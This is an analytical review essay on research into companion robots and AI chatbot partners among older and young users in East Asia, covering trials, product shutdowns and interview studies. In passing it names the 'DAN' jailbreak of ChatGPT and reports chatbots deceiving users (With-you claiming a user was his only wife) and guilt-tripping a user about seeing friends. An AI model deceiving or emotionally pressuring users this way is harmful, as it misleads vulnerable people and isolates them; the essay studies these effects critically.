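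The province of South Jeolla, in south-west South Korea, gave 100 talking robot dogs to people living alone in rented housing in the city of Mokpo. Kim (2026), in *AI robot dogs show clear results in easing depression among elderly*, reports the province's own analysis. Users interacted with the dog 54 times a day on average. The average depression score fell from 7.34 to 2.74, and 32 of the 33 people at risk returned to normal. The share who said they took their medication on time rose from 20% to 80%.

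A fall of 4.6 points is nearly three times the fall among the 278 Hyodol users, who had a similar mix of chat, reminders and music. Some users may have given the answers they thought the province wanted, or been going through a bad spell when they first answered. These explanations are more likely than robot dogs curing 97% of people at risk of depression. The province reported no comparison group. It also had reasons to present the results favourably, as it has since won government support to expand the scheme.

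In a much smaller study from Osaka, *A Conversational Robot for Cognitively Impaired Older People Who Live Alone*, Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2025) put Robohon, a small talking robot, in the homes of 11 people for 16 weeks. Most had mild dementia or a milder decline in memory. Nine finished, and their median loneliness score fell from 37 to 35, a change that chance could easily explain. The researchers calculated that a proper trial would need about 98 people in each group to detect an effect of that size.

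The interviews are more informative than the scores. Four relatives or patients said the robot gave the old person more chances to speak, and one son or daughter said the grandchildren had come over to talk because of it. But an 81-year-old woman dropped out after three months because the robot kept interrupting her video calls with her family. Here the robot directly disrupted human contact, which better software could probably prevent. An 88-year-old woman also left, saying she had no time to play with a robot.

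People can use a device heavily without becoming less lonely. In a Hong Kong study, *A Social Robot in Home Care*, 30 people each kept a robot for six weeks and used its features about 23 times a day. Zhang and Qin (2026) note in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* that research on digital companionship often concentrates on whether people can and will use a product, and doesn't measure loneliness directly.

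Social isolation gets even less attention. Satake and colleagues collected 17 studies of robots, voice assistants and chatbots for older people from several countries, and none measured isolation with a validated scale. South Korean researchers have begun to study it in *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026).

Satake and colleagues put the average improvement in loneliness at 0.35, meaning that scores fell by about a third of the typical spread in people's changes. They had too few good comparison groups, so they used only the scores of people who had the technology. Their average therefore includes any improvement that would have happened without it. In the Tokyo trial, which came out too late for their review, robot users improved by about 0.6 by the same calculation, while the comparison group improved by about 0.1.

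### Whether robots help only in East Asia

Before the Tokyo trial, researchers in Western countries had tested whether robots reduce loneliness, mostly in care homes. Murayama and Takase describe two such trials with good results, one of Sony's robot dog AIBO in long-term care and one of Paro in rest homes and hospitals. Neither robot could hold a conversation, so people outside East Asia can evidently feel less lonely with a robot even if it doesn't say anything comforting.

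A third trial, of the humanoid robot Pepper, found no significant effect on loneliness. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned residents of eight care homes in England and one in Japan to one of two versions of Pepper or to their usual care. Those given a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, in which it talked, played music and games, and called relatives. One version started with information about the resident's cultural background, while the other relied on guesses and might ask an English resident whether he liked sumo wrestling.

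Only 33 residents finished the trial, so it was unlikely to confirm an effect of the size found in Tokyo. On a loneliness scale from 8 to 32, scores fell by 0.6 with the better-informed robot and by 1.6 with the one that guessed, and rose by 0.8 without a robot. These differences are in the same direction as the Tokyo result, but chance could have produced them. Emotional well-being differed significantly between residents with and without a robot. Much of that difference came from the ten residents without one, whose average dropped from 82.8 to 67.6 out of 100. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been upset to see their neighbours get a robot.

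The Pepper trial also can't be used to compare England with Japan. Fifteen residents identified with English culture, fifteen with Indian culture and three with Japanese culture, and the researchers left the Japanese group's loneliness scores out of the comparison between groups.

Murayama and Takase offer two possible reasons why their effect was smaller than Paro's. Japanese people may hide negative feelings such as loneliness more than Westerners do, so a questionnaire would detect less change. Alternatively, the setting may matter, because their participants lived at home and the Paro trial took place in institutions. Their claim that older Japanese people tend to see robots as human and grow fond of them weakens the first explanation, because this tendency should make the effect larger.

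The setting looks like the better explanation. *Wired for companionship*, a meta-analysis of 19 studies with 1,083 older people, found that robots reduced loneliness more in institutions than among people living independently. It also found larger effects in Japan and Turkey than in the United States, the opposite of what we would expect from the first reason. The result for Turkey suggests that the pattern can be explained without a fondness for robots peculiar to East Asia. But studies in different countries may also have used different robots and kinds of participants, so the differences between countries may have little to do with culture.

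### Makers, politeness and novelty

Much of the best evidence comes from studies that involved the companies selling the robots. The Japanese company SECOM, which helped provide the BOCCO emo service, paid for the Tokyo trial. Its staff installed the robots and handed out and collected the questionnaires. According to Murayama and Takase, SECOM had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Hyodol's maker supported the project behind the study of 278 users, and Jung and colleagues state that this support did not influence their conclusions.

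The companies' involvement could have affected the results without either company altering the data. A woman who has enjoyed a robot for a month may want to be kind to the people who lent it to her, and she fills in the questionnaire on the day they collect it. The Tokyo participants completed the questionnaire themselves, and the researchers asked them to be honest. But they all knew whether they had had a robot, and the effect was only about three points.

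Participants in a trial can tell whether they have been given a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues partly solved this problem by not telling residents which version of Pepper they had. Someone who is only being polite, or is pleased to be in a study, should rate both versions equally well. A trial could do the same with a language model by comparing a robot that uses one to answer what people say with an identical-looking robot that only gives greetings and reminders.

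The Tokyo trial's four weeks also fell well short of the three-month barrier that people in the robot industry talk about, so participants returned their robots before most of them would have had time to get bored. In the Osaka study, though, one relative began to find the robot cute in the second or third month, and another said that her mother took about three months to talk to it well. *Wired for companionship* found no reliable link between how long a study lasted and how much loneliness fell, which is mild evidence that the benefit isn't mostly novelty. But none of the studies that Satake and colleagues collected gave people the technology for longer than four months, a short time for someone who may live alone for another ten years.

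### Dignity, deception and surveillance

Some objections to care robots would apply even if every trial had succeeded. The Hyodol doll looks like a small child, calls its owner "Grandmother" and reminds her to take her pills, and many people would find it humiliating to receive one from the state. Kim Choong-ki, a man in his sixties who has been through bankruptcy, divorce and homelessness, told The Korea Herald that the nagging annoyed him at first. Later he started getting up earlier and going for walks again, and he took the doll to the laundromat.

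His change of mind counts against the claim that such a doll must degrade its owner. But he had accepted the doll, and people who feel insulted by the offer can refuse it and never appear in a study. The Pepper trial gives some idea of how common such refusals are. Of 99 eligible residents, 45 agreed to take part. Of those who declined, 14 said they were too tired and only three objected to robots in care homes.

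A more serious worry about dignity is that robots will replace human visits. A South Korean presidential committee has warned that the country could be short of 990,000 care workers by 2043, and a local government that has bought a doll for every old person may be tempted to cut visits. Supporters of the robots reply that the visits often don't exist. Ahn So-hyun, who is 72 and nearly blind, told The Korea Herald that before she had a talking doll, she spent most days without speaking to anyone. The reply is a good one for people in her position, but it doesn't justify cutting anyone's visits. The Hyodol users in the study of 278 kept receiving visits, so their improvement can't show what would happen to people who had only the doll.

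Some users may also withdraw from other people of their own accord. Yoon Jae-duk, who has lived alone for 45 years, said that his conversations at senior centres rarely last long, so he wants to hurry home to talk to his robot, Dasom. He said he can tell it everything difficult in his life. The robot may give him something that the other visitors never did, or it may make him less patient with them. The Tokyo trial found no average loss of contact over four weeks, but Yoon had lived with Dasom for two years.

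The charge of deception concerns whether the comfort depends on a false belief. Jin Deok-soon's daughter died recently, and when Jin tells her Hyodol about her sorrow, it answers that her heart must hurt a lot. The doll has no feelings for her, so if she is comforted because she believes it does, its makers have comforted her with something false. Defenders can answer that people enjoy many things they know are unreal, such as romance games. One of the Osaka participants said she was happy just to have talked to the robot, even when it didn't reply. But she also said it felt like talking to a human being, and none of the four people The Korea Herald interviewed called their robot a machine or a doll.

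Dementia weakens this defence, because a person may know in the morning that the robot is a machine and have forgotten by the evening. Nagata and colleagues add a danger specific to language models. A scripted robot says little that could upset anyone, but a model that talks freely may distress a confused person by contradicting her memories or delusions. A model that agreed with everything would avoid contradicting her but might strengthen her delusions.

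BOCCO emo raises the opposite problem, because a user who forgets that human operators are listening may tell the robot something she would never tell a stranger. Murayama and Takase did not analyse what people said to the robot, to protect their personal information, but the operators had to listen to all of it to do their job.

Hyodol reports on its owner's mood and health, which could save her life after a fall because relatives or the local welfare centre can check on her if she stops answering. Relatives in Osaka were divided about such monitoring. One asked for a function that would confirm the user was still alive, and another worried about recording. Older people may see monitoring differently from their families. Half of the 278 Hyodol users had no formal education, so a signed consent form doesn't guarantee that they understood who would read the reports. A welfare centre could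 ask for an alert only when someone stops responding and leave her moods out of the report, but it would then miss some early signs of depression, which are one of the main reasons welfare centres want the data.

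## What happened to users when a companion was withdrawn

When a company shuts down a companion, researchers can study how losing one affects people, whereas trials show how receiving one does. Someone who quits a chatbot by choice usually has a reason, such as boredom or a new boyfriend, that may also explain how she feels afterwards. A shutdown takes the companion away from bored and devoted users on the same day, whatever else is happening in their lives, so if many of them are miserable that week, the loss is the most likely cause.

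A shutdown is a poor experiment in some ways. Researchers rarely know about it in advance, so they seldom have measurements from before. The people who post about it online are mostly those it upset. Companies also tend to close products that few people still use, and the remaining users are probably more attached than the average buyer. Grief shows that people were attached to a companion, but not that it did them any good, because people can also miss things that harm them.

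### Repairs and memorial services for AIBO

Many owners were shocked when Sony announced the end of its robot dog AIBO in 2006, because they had assumed that a machine couldn't die when someone could always replace its parts. *The Lifecycle of Social Robots* (Kamino, Šabanović and Jung, 2024) credits this description to Emiko Norimatsu, who runs the repair company A-FUN with Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee. By her account, Sony stopped supporting the first generation and making parts for it in 2014, the year A-FUN began its repairs. Between 2006 and 2014, many disappointed owners got rid of AIBOs that had broken down.

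A-FUN warns customers that a repair may cost as much as $700, will take at least two weeks and could fail. Its staff call the work surgery. They have to take parts from other AIBOs, which they call organ donors, and refurbishing one dog takes five or six. In 2014 a few owners gave up one of their AIBOs so A-FUN could repair others. The repairers leave scratches alone, because owners regard them as proof of a shared life and say a dog without them is a different dog.

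Before A-FUN takes donor AIBOs apart, a Buddhist priest, Ōi Bungen, holds a memorial service for them. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) describes the sixth service, in April 2018. Staff had lined up 109 AIBOs on a three-tiered altar in a country temple. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra and moved along the rows with prayer beads, and a small humanoid robot named Palro recited the closing sutra. Afterwards, A-FUN's employees packed the dogs into boxes and sent them off for parts.

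About fifty people watched the service for the 109 AIBOs, and employees outnumbered owners. Unless a few owners had each brought many, most of the AIBOs had no owner there to mourn them. Some donated AIBOs come from people who have lost a parent and feel guilty about putting the parent's robot out with the burnable rubbish. They may be grieving more for the parent than for the robot, and the service gives them a respectful way to part with something the parent loved.

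White and Katsuno argue that people learn to enjoy treating a robot as alive while knowing that it is a machine. Sony's engineers encouraged this by designing the robot dog AIBO to surprise and amuse its owner, partly by disobeying. On this view, a person at a memorial service for AIBOs can find the service funny and moving at once, without deciding whether the robots were alive. White and Katsuno are responding to scholars who explain the services by old Japanese beliefs about spirits in objects. Their argument also offers an alternative to the idea that owners simply believe in robot souls, which is easy to take from news reports of incense and prayers.

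Ōi fits this description well. He told the anthropologists that he had never managed to understand a certain Buddhist teaching by thinking, but that AIBO had taught it to him through feeling. When they pressed him on how, he smiled and answered "divine mercy" in English, like a punch line. His prayer for the dogs refers to the history of cybernetics and leaves open whether AIBO has a spirit. A technology consultant named Matsunaga told the anthropologists that he thinks his possessions have spirit because he wants to think so.

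But White and Katsuno rely mostly on the priest, the head of the repair company and enthusiasts like Matsunaga. An old woman who had brought her only AIBO might have found much less to laugh about. Kamino and colleagues interviewed 13 owners, aged 31 to 76, who had newer robots that still worked. Several of these owners were already afraid of losing them. Some stocked up on spare parts. One woman had chosen Sony's new robot dog over a real one because she couldn't face the death of a pet, and now her greatest fear was that Sony would stop supporting it.

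### The end of Gatebox's Hatsune Miku

Akihiko Kondo had been married to Hatsune Miku for little more than a year when Gatebox announced that it would switch off the machine in which he saw her. Reports disagree about the date. *Otaku in Japan in danger of losing their virtual anime girl wives* (SoraNews24, December 2019) gave the company's deadline as noon on 31 March 2020, but *Imaginary Girlfriend* (Air Mail, April 2020) said the couple would part at the end of May. The Japanese newspaper The Mainichi, quoted in *Fictosexual man who married a hologram can no longer speak with wife* (Boing Boing, 2022), later reported that the service had ended in March. This matches the company's announcement, so 31 March is the better-supported date. The May date may have come from the 31 May deadline for owners to exchange the old machine for a newer one.

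The exchange was free, and it may have satisfied men who lived with Azuma Hikari, Gatebox's own character, because she would return. But according to Air Mail, Hikari would also replace Miku, so Kondo was offered a different character from the one he considered his wife.

On the last day he said goodbye to Miku and went to work, and when he came home the machine showed "network error", according to the New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished. In Orato's *Man enjoys years-long relationship with computer-generated hologram* (2024), he says that he wrote a farewell message on his blog in tears, felt lonely for a few days, and then realised that Miku had never been inside the device and that he could keep her alive in his mind. "A few days" may be too short, because he was looking back after four years and Orato's translation gets the date of his wedding wrong. But he has stayed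 with Miku. Ryall reports that he eats breakfast with a life-size Miku doll, calls out "I'm home" to it in the evening and takes it for drives at weekends, moving it by wheelchair.

Kondo had commissioned the doll before the shutdown. He also had Miku's songs, the software that sings them and a stuffed Miku he had owned for years, so the shutdown took away only one of several forms in which he knew her. That was the form that answered him, but its answers had been few and simple. He had always had to imagine most of what she thought, and he could go on doing so afterward. A language model writes its half of every conversation, so someone who has relied on one for years may find it much harder to imagine that half without it.

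A player with the original cartridge of Konami's *LovePlus* can still switch on his console and see his virtual girlfriend. The 2019 phone version, *LovePlus Every*, depended on Konami's servers, so players lost access when the company closed it in August 2020, less than a year after its release.

### Taking a robot back from older people

All these accounts come from people whom a journalist or anthropologist sought out. *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023) could follow everyone who lost a companion, because the study itself lent out the robots and took them back. It placed Robohon, the small talking robot, in the homes of 13 people in the northern suburbs of Osaka. Their average age was 83, and most had some cognitive decline. The loans lasted one to four months, and the participants were questioned on the day the robot was removed and again two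 months later.

Twelve of the 13 said they had felt lonely without the robot. For nine of them the loneliness lasted a week or less, often because something else, such as housework, day care or eye trouble, took up their attention. Three said it lasted a month or more. One of these women still thought of the robot about seven times a day after two months. A neighbour lent her an animal-shaped thermometer that could say a few phrases, and she met a robot dog at her day-care centre, but she preferred Robohon because it could talk.

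A woman in a nursing home fared worst. She had often screamed before she got the robot, and once it was gone she screamed more, especially at night. Her caregiver realised only then how much the robot had calmed her, and thought nobody should bring it back if they were going to remove it again.

The participants' loneliness ratings don't quite match what they said in the interviews. Their average agreement with "I feel lonely", on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.8 on the day the robot was removed to 2.8 two months later, although most of them said by then that they had long since got over the removal. They may have stopped missing the robot but become lonelier in general, or something else may have changed in those two months.

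The bigger gap is that nobody asked them to rate their loneliness before the robot arrived. If the average was 2.8 then too, the robot made them less lonely for a few months, and then they were back where they began. If it was 1.8, they ended up lonelier than if they had never had the robot. The study can't show which happened, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to lend robots to old people.

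The researchers also left out three people who bought a Robohon when they had to return theirs, because those three never went without one. These buyers were probably among the most attached, so the results from the remaining participants may understate how hard the loss would be for the whole group. Two other participants withdrew from the study.

None of the 13 regretted having had the robot. They felt about as close to it after two months (an average of 4.6 out of 5) as on the day it left (4.7). On a separate questionnaire, they were more comfortable with closeness to the robot than to other people. This could mean that the robot was taking the place of people, but one woman said that talking to Robohon had made her less shy, and that she still enjoyed it when people at her day-care centre spoke to her. Another woman also kept some of the benefit after the robot left. She continued to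 get up and open her curtains on time, as it used to ask her to.

### Jibo, Replika and GPT-4o

Jibo was an American household robot that looked like a jointed desk lamp, chatted and played music. In March 2019, about 18 months after the first ones were switched on, the robots said goodbye to their owners and performed a last dance. The company that owned the technology hadn't yet said when it would turn off the servers. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* reports that some owners had grown attached to the robot and were preparing for its end, and that one letter to it began "Dear Jibo, I loved you". Kamino and colleagues also describe an analysis of Twitter posts about the ends of several robots, including Jibo and a Mars rover, which found that people mourned them in much the same language they use for living things. But the people who mourned the Mars rover had never lived with it, so this language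 is weak evidence of personal loss.

Replika is an American chatbot app whose users can set up their companion as a friend or a romantic partner. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play without warning. The companions kept their names and faces, but many responded coldly or changed the subject when a user flirted with them. Some users said their partner had been lobotomised, and moderators of a Replika forum posted information on suicide prevention. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

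In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that many users felt their companion was no longer the same individual. The more they felt this, the more they mourned and the less they valued the new version. Users also reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Some of the anger must have come from customers who had lost a feature they paid for, but that loss alone would not easily explain why users said that somebody had died.

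Some people used GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, as a companion, although OpenAI never sold it as one. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI permanently removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when the company said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

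In *"Please, Don't Kill the Only Model That Still Feels Human"*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the first protest. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, while others had lost what they regarded as a companion. Much of the anger was about having no choice.

### Keeping a body or a copy

Culture seems to have shaped the memorial services more than the attachment behind them. The services look like the most Japanese of these reactions. Temples in Japan have held services for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, so A-FUN had a custom to adapt. The United States has no equally familiar custom for a broken Jibo. The services also depended on A-FUN having 109 bodies to put on an altar and needing their parts. Kondo, who is also Japanese, wrote a blog post when he lost Miku, much as an American wrote a letter to Jibo.

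Protest seems to depend mainly on whether the company can undo its decision. Luka and OpenAI could restore an old version quickly, and both did so after complaints. Sony couldn't easily restart a closed production line, so its customers turned to repair. Even so, Nobuyuki Norimatsu believes that the services helped persuade Sony to bring out a new robot dog in 2018. If he is right, they had some of the effect of a protest. In China, women reacted in several of these ways at once when a start-up closed Him, an app that phoned them in an artificial voice, as a boyfriend would. Rest of World's *These women fell in love with an AI-voiced chatbot. Then it died* (2023) describes how they recorded his calls, cloned his voice and looked for investors to keep him going.

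When a companion robot stops working, its owner still has the body. Some people keep a dead AIBO on display, and others donate it and like to think that it lives on in another dog. Chatbot users have only their old conversations, which they can reread or paste into another company's model with a description of the character to continue the relationship there. *Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a chatbot app that was closing, and found that some tried to rebuild their companion elsewhere. The new model may be able to repeat all the old stories but in a different voice, which is close to what Replika's users complained about.

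Owners of robots whose memories can move to a new body disagree about whether a copy would be an adequate replacement. After an earthquake in January 2024, the head of GROOVE X told worried LOVOT owners not to feel guilty about leaving their robots behind, because the robots' memories were safe online. One owner told Kamino and colleagues that if his LOVOT burned, he would be grateful to have its memories moved to a new body. But a woman with one of Sony's robot dogs said she wouldn't know how to cope with a new body that remembered everything.

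Keeping a companion's memories can also be painful. One man inherited his mother's robot dog, which had been with her in hospital when people could not visit. He looks so much like her that the dog mistook him for her and came to him every day as if searching for her. He and his wife found this so hard to watch that they erased its memories, which are what a chatbot user would most want to save. They kept the dog and still play with it at the hour his mother used to.

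A language model that runs on a user's own computer is something like the *LovePlus* cartridge, since no company can withdraw it or change how it talks. Most people use a companion on a company's servers and can lose it overnight. The amount of warning may also matter. Kondo had more than three months' warning and Replika's users had none, but their products differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show how much the warning helped. A company that plans a shutdown could let researchers question its users a month before and again six months later.

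## Users of language-model partners in China, Japan and South Korea

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 people about their AI partners. Half of them had also played otome or other role-playing games. People like them can describe what a chatbot gives them that a scripted character didn't. Because they live in the same country and use many of the same apps as before, their accounts come closer to isolating the technology's effect than a comparison between, for example, Japanese gamers in 2009 and American chatbot users today.

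### Who the researchers found

Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had been in romantic or near-romantic relationships with chatbots for between one month and almost five years. Nearly all were under 35, and 25 used the pronoun "she". The researchers recruited them on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing pictures and long posts, where about 70% of users are women. They contacted more than 200 bloggers and accepted only people who had posted or commented about their AI partner at least ten times.

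Two other teams recruited on the same app. For *The Real Her?*, Zhang and Li (2025) interviewed 14 women for about half an hour each. The women had said they were in love or intimate with an AI, but many then described it as a friend. For *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 15 women and one man, aged 19 to 38, who had all spent at least three weeks with the same character, With-you. The Chinese social and dating app Soul introduced him as an AI boyfriend in September 2024. Lai also talked to him daily from March to June 2025 and kept a diary.

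*'My Dataset of Love'* (Wang, Pang and Hui, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 people who were dating an AI and 11 who weren't, six of them romance-game players. It shares authors and probably some participants with the study by Pang and colleagues. Both studies include an AI partner called Warm and another called Zero, which its owner built herself. When the two studies agree, the evidence may come from the same woman, so they may not independently confirm each other.

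For the fifth study, *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, Huang, Zou and Huang (2025) read 2,485 existing posts rather than recruiting volunteers. Women had written the posts in a group about human-machine love on Douban, a Chinese discussion site. The posts run only to October 2023, and many date from before the release of ChatGPT, when chatbots were much weaker.

As with the earlier fieldwork, these studies mostly leave out people who soon lost interest, and their counts can't show how common an experience is among Chinese users.

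People more often started because of a trend, an advertisement or a friend than because of loneliness. Those influences came up in 21 of Pang and colleagues' 30 interviews, while an emotional gap such as heartbreak or social anxiety came up in 12. Some people mentioned both. Many had followed Lisa, a Chinese blogger who became famous in 2024 for dating "DAN", a flirtatious version of ChatGPT that users get by typing in special instructions. Marketing probably helped too. Of the 1,037 popular Xiaohongshu posts about AI romance that Wang and colleagues sorted, 593 were about particular apps, and the comments on those posts were mostly advertisements or recommendations.

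### What has changed since romance games

The most obvious change is that the partner can respond to whatever the user types, which a scripted character can't do. One of Zhang and Li's interviewees told her chatbot about a quarrel she had just had with her roommate and felt better. A man in Pang and colleagues' study sends his AI boyfriend pictures of his lunch and asks what he is having. Women who had played otome games told Zhang and Li that AI partners seemed more intelligent because they could respond to any prompt, although the answers were sometimes out of character.

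Language-model partners also have no fixed story. Some users write their own. One of Zhang and Li's interviewees invents a character and a plot, plays it through, then starts again with somebody new, often because she loses patience after a few days. She uses a language model as something like an endless supply of short romance games, and the lack of an ending doesn't keep her attached. Other users have no plot at all. One woman told Pang and colleagues that the build-up of a hundred good mornings and good nights made her partner real. *LovePlus* was designed to create the same effect with its clock and appointments.

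Users can also shape the partner. Nineteen of the 30 had designed theirs to have qualities they found lacking in the people around them, but not all of the users designed a partner that flattered them. One woman modeled her chatbot on a man she had a crush on and wrote into the instructions that he didn't like her. When she asked whether she could be its girlfriend, it said no, and she felt rejected again. Another gave her chatbot the jealousy and temper of a violent ex-boyfriend whom she missed in spite of herself, then gradually made it kinder. Language models do tend to agree with their users, but a determined user can apparently get one to refuse by asking it to. It is unclear whether such a refusal is anything like being refused by a person.

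The effects of users being unable to shape a partner's personality are clearest on Soul, where the company wrote With-you's. He is a "bossy CEO", a rich and possessive type familiar from Chinese romance fiction. Some women in the Douban group had trained their own chatbots to behave like this, and Huang and colleagues quote one who found it thrilling. On Soul, the same type mostly annoyed users. When one woman told With-you to slow down, he replied that he was her husband and entitled to be affectionate. When he kept asking another to buy things, she pointed out that a CEO ought to be paying her.

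With-you also called one woman "baby" from the start, and several others disliked how quickly he became intimate. Lai and Cheon attribute this to *hanxu*, a Chinese ideal of reserve in which closeness has to grow slowly. They may be right, but they interviewed only Chinese users, and many people elsewhere would also be put off by a stranger who called them "baby" in his first message. Two of Zhang and Li's interviewees, also Chinese, told their chatbots to act as boyfriends immediately and didn't object to the pace. Because these two had chosen the pace, the women who complained about With-you seem to have objected less to the speed itself than to not having chosen it.

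Sharing With-you with other users was also a problem. Lai and Cheon's first author opened Soul and saw other women calling themselves his wife and posting their chats with him. She felt betrayed and confronted him, and he denied it. The women in Tokyo who married Kento Fuwa together knew they were sharing him. A game character gives everyone the same speech, and nobody takes it as a promise to her in particular. But With-you answered each woman personally and had told the first author she was his only wife, so the discovery felt like catching a liar. Other users also came to see him as a "player".

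The last change is for the worse, as partners have become less consistent. A game character stays as the writers made him, but an AI partner forgets things, and his manner can change when the company updates the model. With-you once called a woman by somebody else's name. Another user said her partner had the memory of a goldfish and that she had to introduce herself again after switching from text to voice. In Pang and colleagues' study, one woman said that after an update her lover seemed to have been replaced by a customer service representative wearing his face.

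Some users invent explanations for these lapses. One decided that her partner was having a bad day. Another wrote a car crash into their story and gave him amnesia, to avoid admitting that the program had run out of room for their earlier conversations. Romance-game players never had to do this work. It is a little like looking after a Tamagotchi and may strengthen the attachment in the same way, but several users found it tiring.

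Most of Zhang and Li's interviewees said that losing their chat history wouldn't upset them, because the conversations were repetitive and they could always start a new one. Many of them thought of the chatbot as a friend, and some had used it for only two months, while some of Pang and colleagues' participants had years of history to lose. Most of these interviews took place in 2024 and early 2025. Chatbots' memory has improved since then, so complaints about forgotten names may soon be out of date. Complaints about drift will probably continue, because companies keep replacing their models.

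Running a model at home keeps it out of a company's reach, but it can still fail. The woman who built Zero kept it on her own machine, and one day the files stopped working. She had recently broken up with the girlfriend who helped her make it, and she took the failure as Zero's reaction to the break-up. She got it running again. Zero had turned her down as a girlfriend before the failure and still does, and she now thinks of it as family.

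Some women told Zhang and Li that a better AI might eventually replace otome games for them. One of them also said that the games, unlike a chatbot, give her things to share with her friends, such as plush toys.

### Friends, boyfriends and husbands

Eight of Pang and colleagues' 30 interviewees said they had become less interested in seeing friends and family. The man who photographs his lunch said he now wants to show such things to his AI partner before anyone else. A woman on Soul told Lai and Cheon that With-you was quicker and more convenient than her friends. People describe this mild displacement in themselves without being pushed.

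Occasionally a chatbot directly discourages its user from spending time with other people. One man said that whenever he mentions going out with female friends, his AI girlfriend goes quiet and says she hopes he won't forget her while he is enjoying himself, which makes him feel guilty. A scripted character could say the same line, but not in response to his plans for that evening.

The worst case in the study involved a woman who was out of work because of illness. Her therapist had suggested that she talk to an AI to relieve her feelings. She began to bully it and enjoyed its apologies. Her friends noticed that she had become calculating and got upset if anyone disagreed with her, and the therapist then advised her to rely on it less. She also lost patience with her dog after simulating a pet that never made a mess.

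Other users described benefits. The woman who had modelled her chatbot on a violent ex-boyfriend said she had been suicidal after the break-up and was now confident, and calmer with customers who complained. Another woman got on better with her human partner after venting her frustration to the AI. In the Douban group, a woman had taught her chatbot to ask what she thought instead of deciding for her, and six months later found herself doing the same on a date with a real person. Huang and colleagues also quote women who used a chatbot to practise saying no to sex and resolved to say it to men.

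Pang and colleagues attribute the mixed results to what they call the AI amplifier effect. They argue that a chatbot strengthens whatever state its user arrives in, so people who want to recover do, while those who want to hide from others withdraw further. They also think it helps users to monitor their own habits and talk to other users.

The idea is attractive but hard to test with interviews. The only evidence that a user arrived wanting to recover is her own account, which she gave after she had recovered. If she had got worse, she might have remembered arriving in a different mood.

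The study's good and bad outcomes also overlap. One woman said she is proud that she no longer needs to rely on "any men or friends". Pang and colleagues count this as empowerment, but they also list her among the users who have lost interest in other people's company. The same list includes the woman who modeled her AI partner on her crush, although she says it encourages her to go out and meet people. These classifications may still be correct, since a person can feel stronger while seeing less of her friends. Whether that is a good result depends partly on what those friendships were like.

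Two women in Zhang and Li's study show why it is difficult to say whether attachment to an AI or trouble with friends came first. One fell out with her friends, then stopped going out with them and spent more time with her AI. The other grew attached to her AI first, then had a serious argument with friends who felt she had dropped them.

Ten of Pang and colleagues' participants also had a human partner. One called her husband a daily necessity and her AI her soulmate. Another would take a mortgage problem to her human partner because an AI could do nothing about it. When asked what an AI couldn't replace, participants mostly named bodies, shared homes and other people's recognition of the couple. Nine of the 30 hoped their AI partner would one day have a body. The Chinese otome players who hired someone to play their character for a day also wanted touch, so language models' better conversation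 hasn't removed that wish.

For single people, the worry is more that an AI partner will raise their standards for a human one. A student on Soul told Lai and Cheon that With-you had given her a more ideal picture of a partner, and that she might rather not date if she couldn't find someone like him. In the survey of 503 Chinese users, wishing a character were real was similarly linked to not wanting to marry. But another woman on Soul used With-you to practise dating and gain confidence, and a third, in Pang and colleagues' study, said that if she met someone in real life, she would tell her AI honestly and end the relationship.

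Both effects can happen to one person. In a March 2020 post in the Douban group, a woman under the pseudonym Guo scolds herself for never having refused her boyfriend and says she won't fall for that again. In a post from that July under the same pseudonym, the writer says nobody in the real world is like her AI companion and that her interest in ordinary romance has faded. If the same woman wrote both posts, she learned something useful for a relationship before her interest in having one faded.

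### Pressure to marry, and secrecy

Single women in China who are approaching 30 may be called "leftover women" and accused of being too picky. Of the five studies, Huang and colleagues' has the most detail on how this stigma relates to chatbot use. About a tenth of the users they studied stressed that an AI relationship was private and under their control, which the researchers connect with escaping the stigma of being single and expectations about children. One woman liked spending a whole day with her AI boyfriend without worrying about gossip.

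Another user, referred to as Li, had longed for love but held back because she dreaded the questions about marriage and children that would follow. When she told her chatbot this, it replied that the decision was hers alone. She found that liberating, though a program that tends to please its users would give almost anyone a similar answer.

Li wanted a relationship but was avoiding what her family and neighbours would think of it, which doesn't fit the usual picture of displacement. For a woman in her position, less questioning might improve her chances of marrying more than taking the chatbot away. The number of women in her position is unknown. The posts are a few lines long, nobody could ask follow-up questions, and none of the questions Pang and colleagues published for their own interviews is about pressure to marry.

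Secrecy came up more often. In eight of Pang and colleagues' 30 interviews, people described hiding the relationship, usually because friends or relatives might think them deluded. Yet everyone in the study had posted about their AI partner online, where strangers could read about it. One of Zhang and Li's interviewees wouldn't share her experiences in online communities either, because they felt too personal.

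Several interviewees told Pang and colleagues that they were relieved not to have to defend themselves. The interviewers had said at the outset that they used chatbots and had long played otome games and the like, and two had tried AI intimacy. Participants contrasted the interviewers with outsiders who asked if they had just been lonely. Participants probably spoke more freely as a result, but they may also have played down their regrets to researchers who seemed sympathetic. Pang and colleagues admit that their own familiarity could make them too favourable.

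Otome games seem to have made AI partners easier to explain. Five participants described their relationship as an extension of the games, a hobby that many young Chinese women already understand. Lisa, the blogger, introduced DAN to her mother, who praised him for looking after her daughter, according to Wang and colleagues. By contrast, Akihiko Kondo's family refused to come to his wedding. But Lisa was a popular influencer with a charming story, and eight people who hide their partners are a better indication of how ordinary users expect their families to react.

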